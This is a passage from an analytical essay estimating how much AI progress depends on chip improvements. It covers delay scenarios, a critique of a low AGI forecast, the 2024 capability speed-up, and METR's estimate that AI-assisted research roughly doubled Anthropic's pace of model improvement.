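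| What makes up the shortfall | Growth per year | Chips 10 times worse | Chips 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in all training compute | 5× | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Higher spending only | 3.5× | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Better chips only, at the recent rate per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 years | 11.5 years |
| Better chips only, doubling every two years | 1.41× | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

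The estimate of a 1.4-year delay assumes that budgets, training times and chip performance would all have grown at their actual rates from a lower starting point. The delay might have been longer, because investors put money into AI in response to impressive results. With worse chips, those results would have come later, so spending might have grown more slowly.

The 1.8-year delay assumes that developers pay more. By Epoch's estimates, Llama 3.1 405B would then have cost $500 million instead of $50 million, and Grok 4 $5 billion instead of $500 million. With chips a hundred times worse, Grok 4 would have cost $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, so that single training run would use about 5% of a year's spending. It would be physically possible but hard to justify to investors. If the chips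 were also worse per joule, the run would need more electricity too.

The delay would be 6.6 years if nobody raised their budget and everyone waited for chips to improve at the pace of Moore's Law. A university lab with a fixed grant was closer to this situation than a large company was. Moravec also assumed in his forecast that researchers would get more computing only because machines got cheaper.

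These figures exclude software progress. If each year training compute grows fivefold and software improves tenfold, their combined effect grows 50-fold, and chips that were ten times worse would delay progress by only about seven months. The actual delay would probably be longer, because worse chips would also slow the experiments that improve software.

For the years since 2020, it seems most realistic that chips ten times worse would have delayed AI by one to three years. The delay should be longer than 1.4 years because worse chips would also have affected investment and research, but much shorter than 6.6 years because developers were clearly willing to spend more.

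If chips had not improved at all since the K20X of 2012, it would have taken about 4.1 million K20Xs to replace the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B, because the H100's 16-bit speed is about 250 times the K20X's FP32 speed. At 235 watts each, the K20Xs would draw nearly a gigawatt, compared with 11 megawatts for the H100s. From 2012 to 2024, everything other than chip speed increased training compute about 40,000-fold, or 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, making up the missing factor of 250 would take another six years, so a model trained in 2024 would instead have come around 2030.

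### A forecast based on slow hardware

In a 2023 paper for a forecasting contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They defined it as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps to get their estimate. Two of the steps depend mainly on hardware: a 16% chance that an AGI could do the work of one person for less than $25 an hour, and a 46% chance that the world could build enough chips and power plants.

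These two steps lower the forecast a lot, but even if both were certain, the probabilities of the other eight would multiply to only 5.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years, a doubling every 2.3 years, which is slightly slower than Moore's Law. So far this looks about right if the number format stays fixed. The 16-bit speed per dollar of leading AI supercomputers has grown 36% a year, which would give about a hundredfold gain over 15 years. If shorter formats are included, performance per dollar has grown 49% a year, which would give about a 400-fold gain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected most of the gains to come from chip design and saw no replacement for the transistor, and both expectations have held.

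Their estimate of how much computing AGI would need looks much weaker. They based it on the brain, which they put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and 10,000 times as much. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so matching one brain would take 100,000 to a million H100s. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, so by this estimate it could run the equivalent of between one and 15 people.

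Current models need far less. DeepSeek's largest model uses 49 billion parameters per token, which takes about 98 billion operations. At 100 tokens a second, faster than anyone can talk, that is about 10¹³ operations a second, a thousandth of the bottom of the 80% range. Such models still can't do every job, and one that could might need much more computing. But running costs don't look like the main obstacle. In the test of multi-token prediction described earlier, generating 150 tokens a second on a GB300 cost about $1.27 an hour without the technique and 6 cents with it.

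AI has also advanced quickly since the forecast. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI lists GPT-3.5 at about 119, GPT-4 of March 2023 at 126 and Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 at 154. The rise from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro was about four times the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The best score has since kept rising by about 14 points a year.

The 0.4% forecast now looks much too low, although it can't be proved wrong before 2043 and its criteria are demanding, including cheap, capable robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were roughly right about chips but probably reached the wrong conclusion, because AI became more capable without the brain-level computing power they thought it would need.

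### The speed-up in 2024

If hardware decides when AI advances, faster progress in AI should follow faster progress in chips. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures and found strong evidence of a change in three of them: the ECI, a mathematics index, and the length of task that AI can complete half the time, which is measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The best fit used separate trends for ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

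The dates don't match the improvement in chips very well.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Computing power of new AI chips grows about sixfold in a year |
| April 2024 | Growth in the best ECI score speeds up by 90% |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini |
| October 2024 | Growth in METR's task length speeds up by 40% |
| From mid-2024 | Chip performance per dollar roughly doubles as buyers move to Blackwell |

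Epoch AI's two dates for faster growth are probably accurate only to within several months, since the ECI began rising faster before the first reasoning model. Even so, chip performance per dollar had barely risen for more than a year when AI progress sped up, and most of the large gain from Blackwell came afterwards. The 2023 surge in chip purchases fits the timing better, but it came from higher spending on chips that were already on the market.

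The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI notes that it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. A general increase in computing power should have helped with WeirdML too, so this pattern suggests that new training methods mattered more. The evidence is limited because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

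Cheaper inference (running a finished model) may still have made reasoning models practical. These models write much more text per answer, and they also write many trial solutions during training. Lu cites the *AI Index 2025*, which found that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. A company could therefore have a model of that quality write 100 times as much text per answer and still pay less than before.

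Better chips explain little of that fall. Even growing at 49% a year, performance per dollar would have risen only 2.2-fold in two years, which is just over one of the roughly eight doublings in a 280-fold gain. The rest must have come mainly from smaller models that were just as good, better software and lower profit margins.

Hardware mattered more over a longer period. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, released in 2019, but became very useful at the scale of GPT-4. Years of growth in compute, partly from better chips, made the method worth trying, but the chips didn't determine that it would arrive in 2024.

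### Anthropic's speed-up since late 2025

A second speed-up may be under way. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the AI developer Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from AI helping with the research.

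The estimate warrants caution. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. However, METR saw data on unreleased models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

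Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress without faster growth in training compute requires a much larger speed-up in research. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.) Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves tenfold. In natural logarithms, compute contributes 1.6 and software 2.3, for a total of 3.9. If compute still contributes 1.6, doubling the total to 7.8 requires software to contribute 6.2, or 2.7 times as much as before.

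Software progress depends on researchers' work and the compute they use for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute doesn't change, researchers would have to get 2.7², or about seven times, as much done. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten once the easier ideas have run out. Anthropic's employees report gains of a similar size. *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, whose median estimate was that AI raised their output about fourfold. Cotra cites later informal reports of about 12-fold. People often overestimate such gains, so these reports are weak evidence.

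Experiment compute probably did change, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing to match. The argument uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share attributes about 44% of the speed-up to AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. Tadepalli's objection is reasonable, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. But Tadepalli infers the increase in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, and there is no public figure for it.

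Cheaper inference probably helped here more than it did in 2024. AI assistants that write code and run experiments are agents that use long contexts, and such agents gained most from the larger memory and faster links of recent chips. The timing also fits, since Blackwell chips made up most new spending by late 2025. But Anthropic also relies heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips, and cheap computing wouldn't have helped if the models had been too weak to do useful research.

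Anthropic could also afford far more computing than a year earlier. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year. If its spending on chips grew at the same rate and performance per dollar rose 49% a year, better chips would account for only about 15% of the growth in its computing power.
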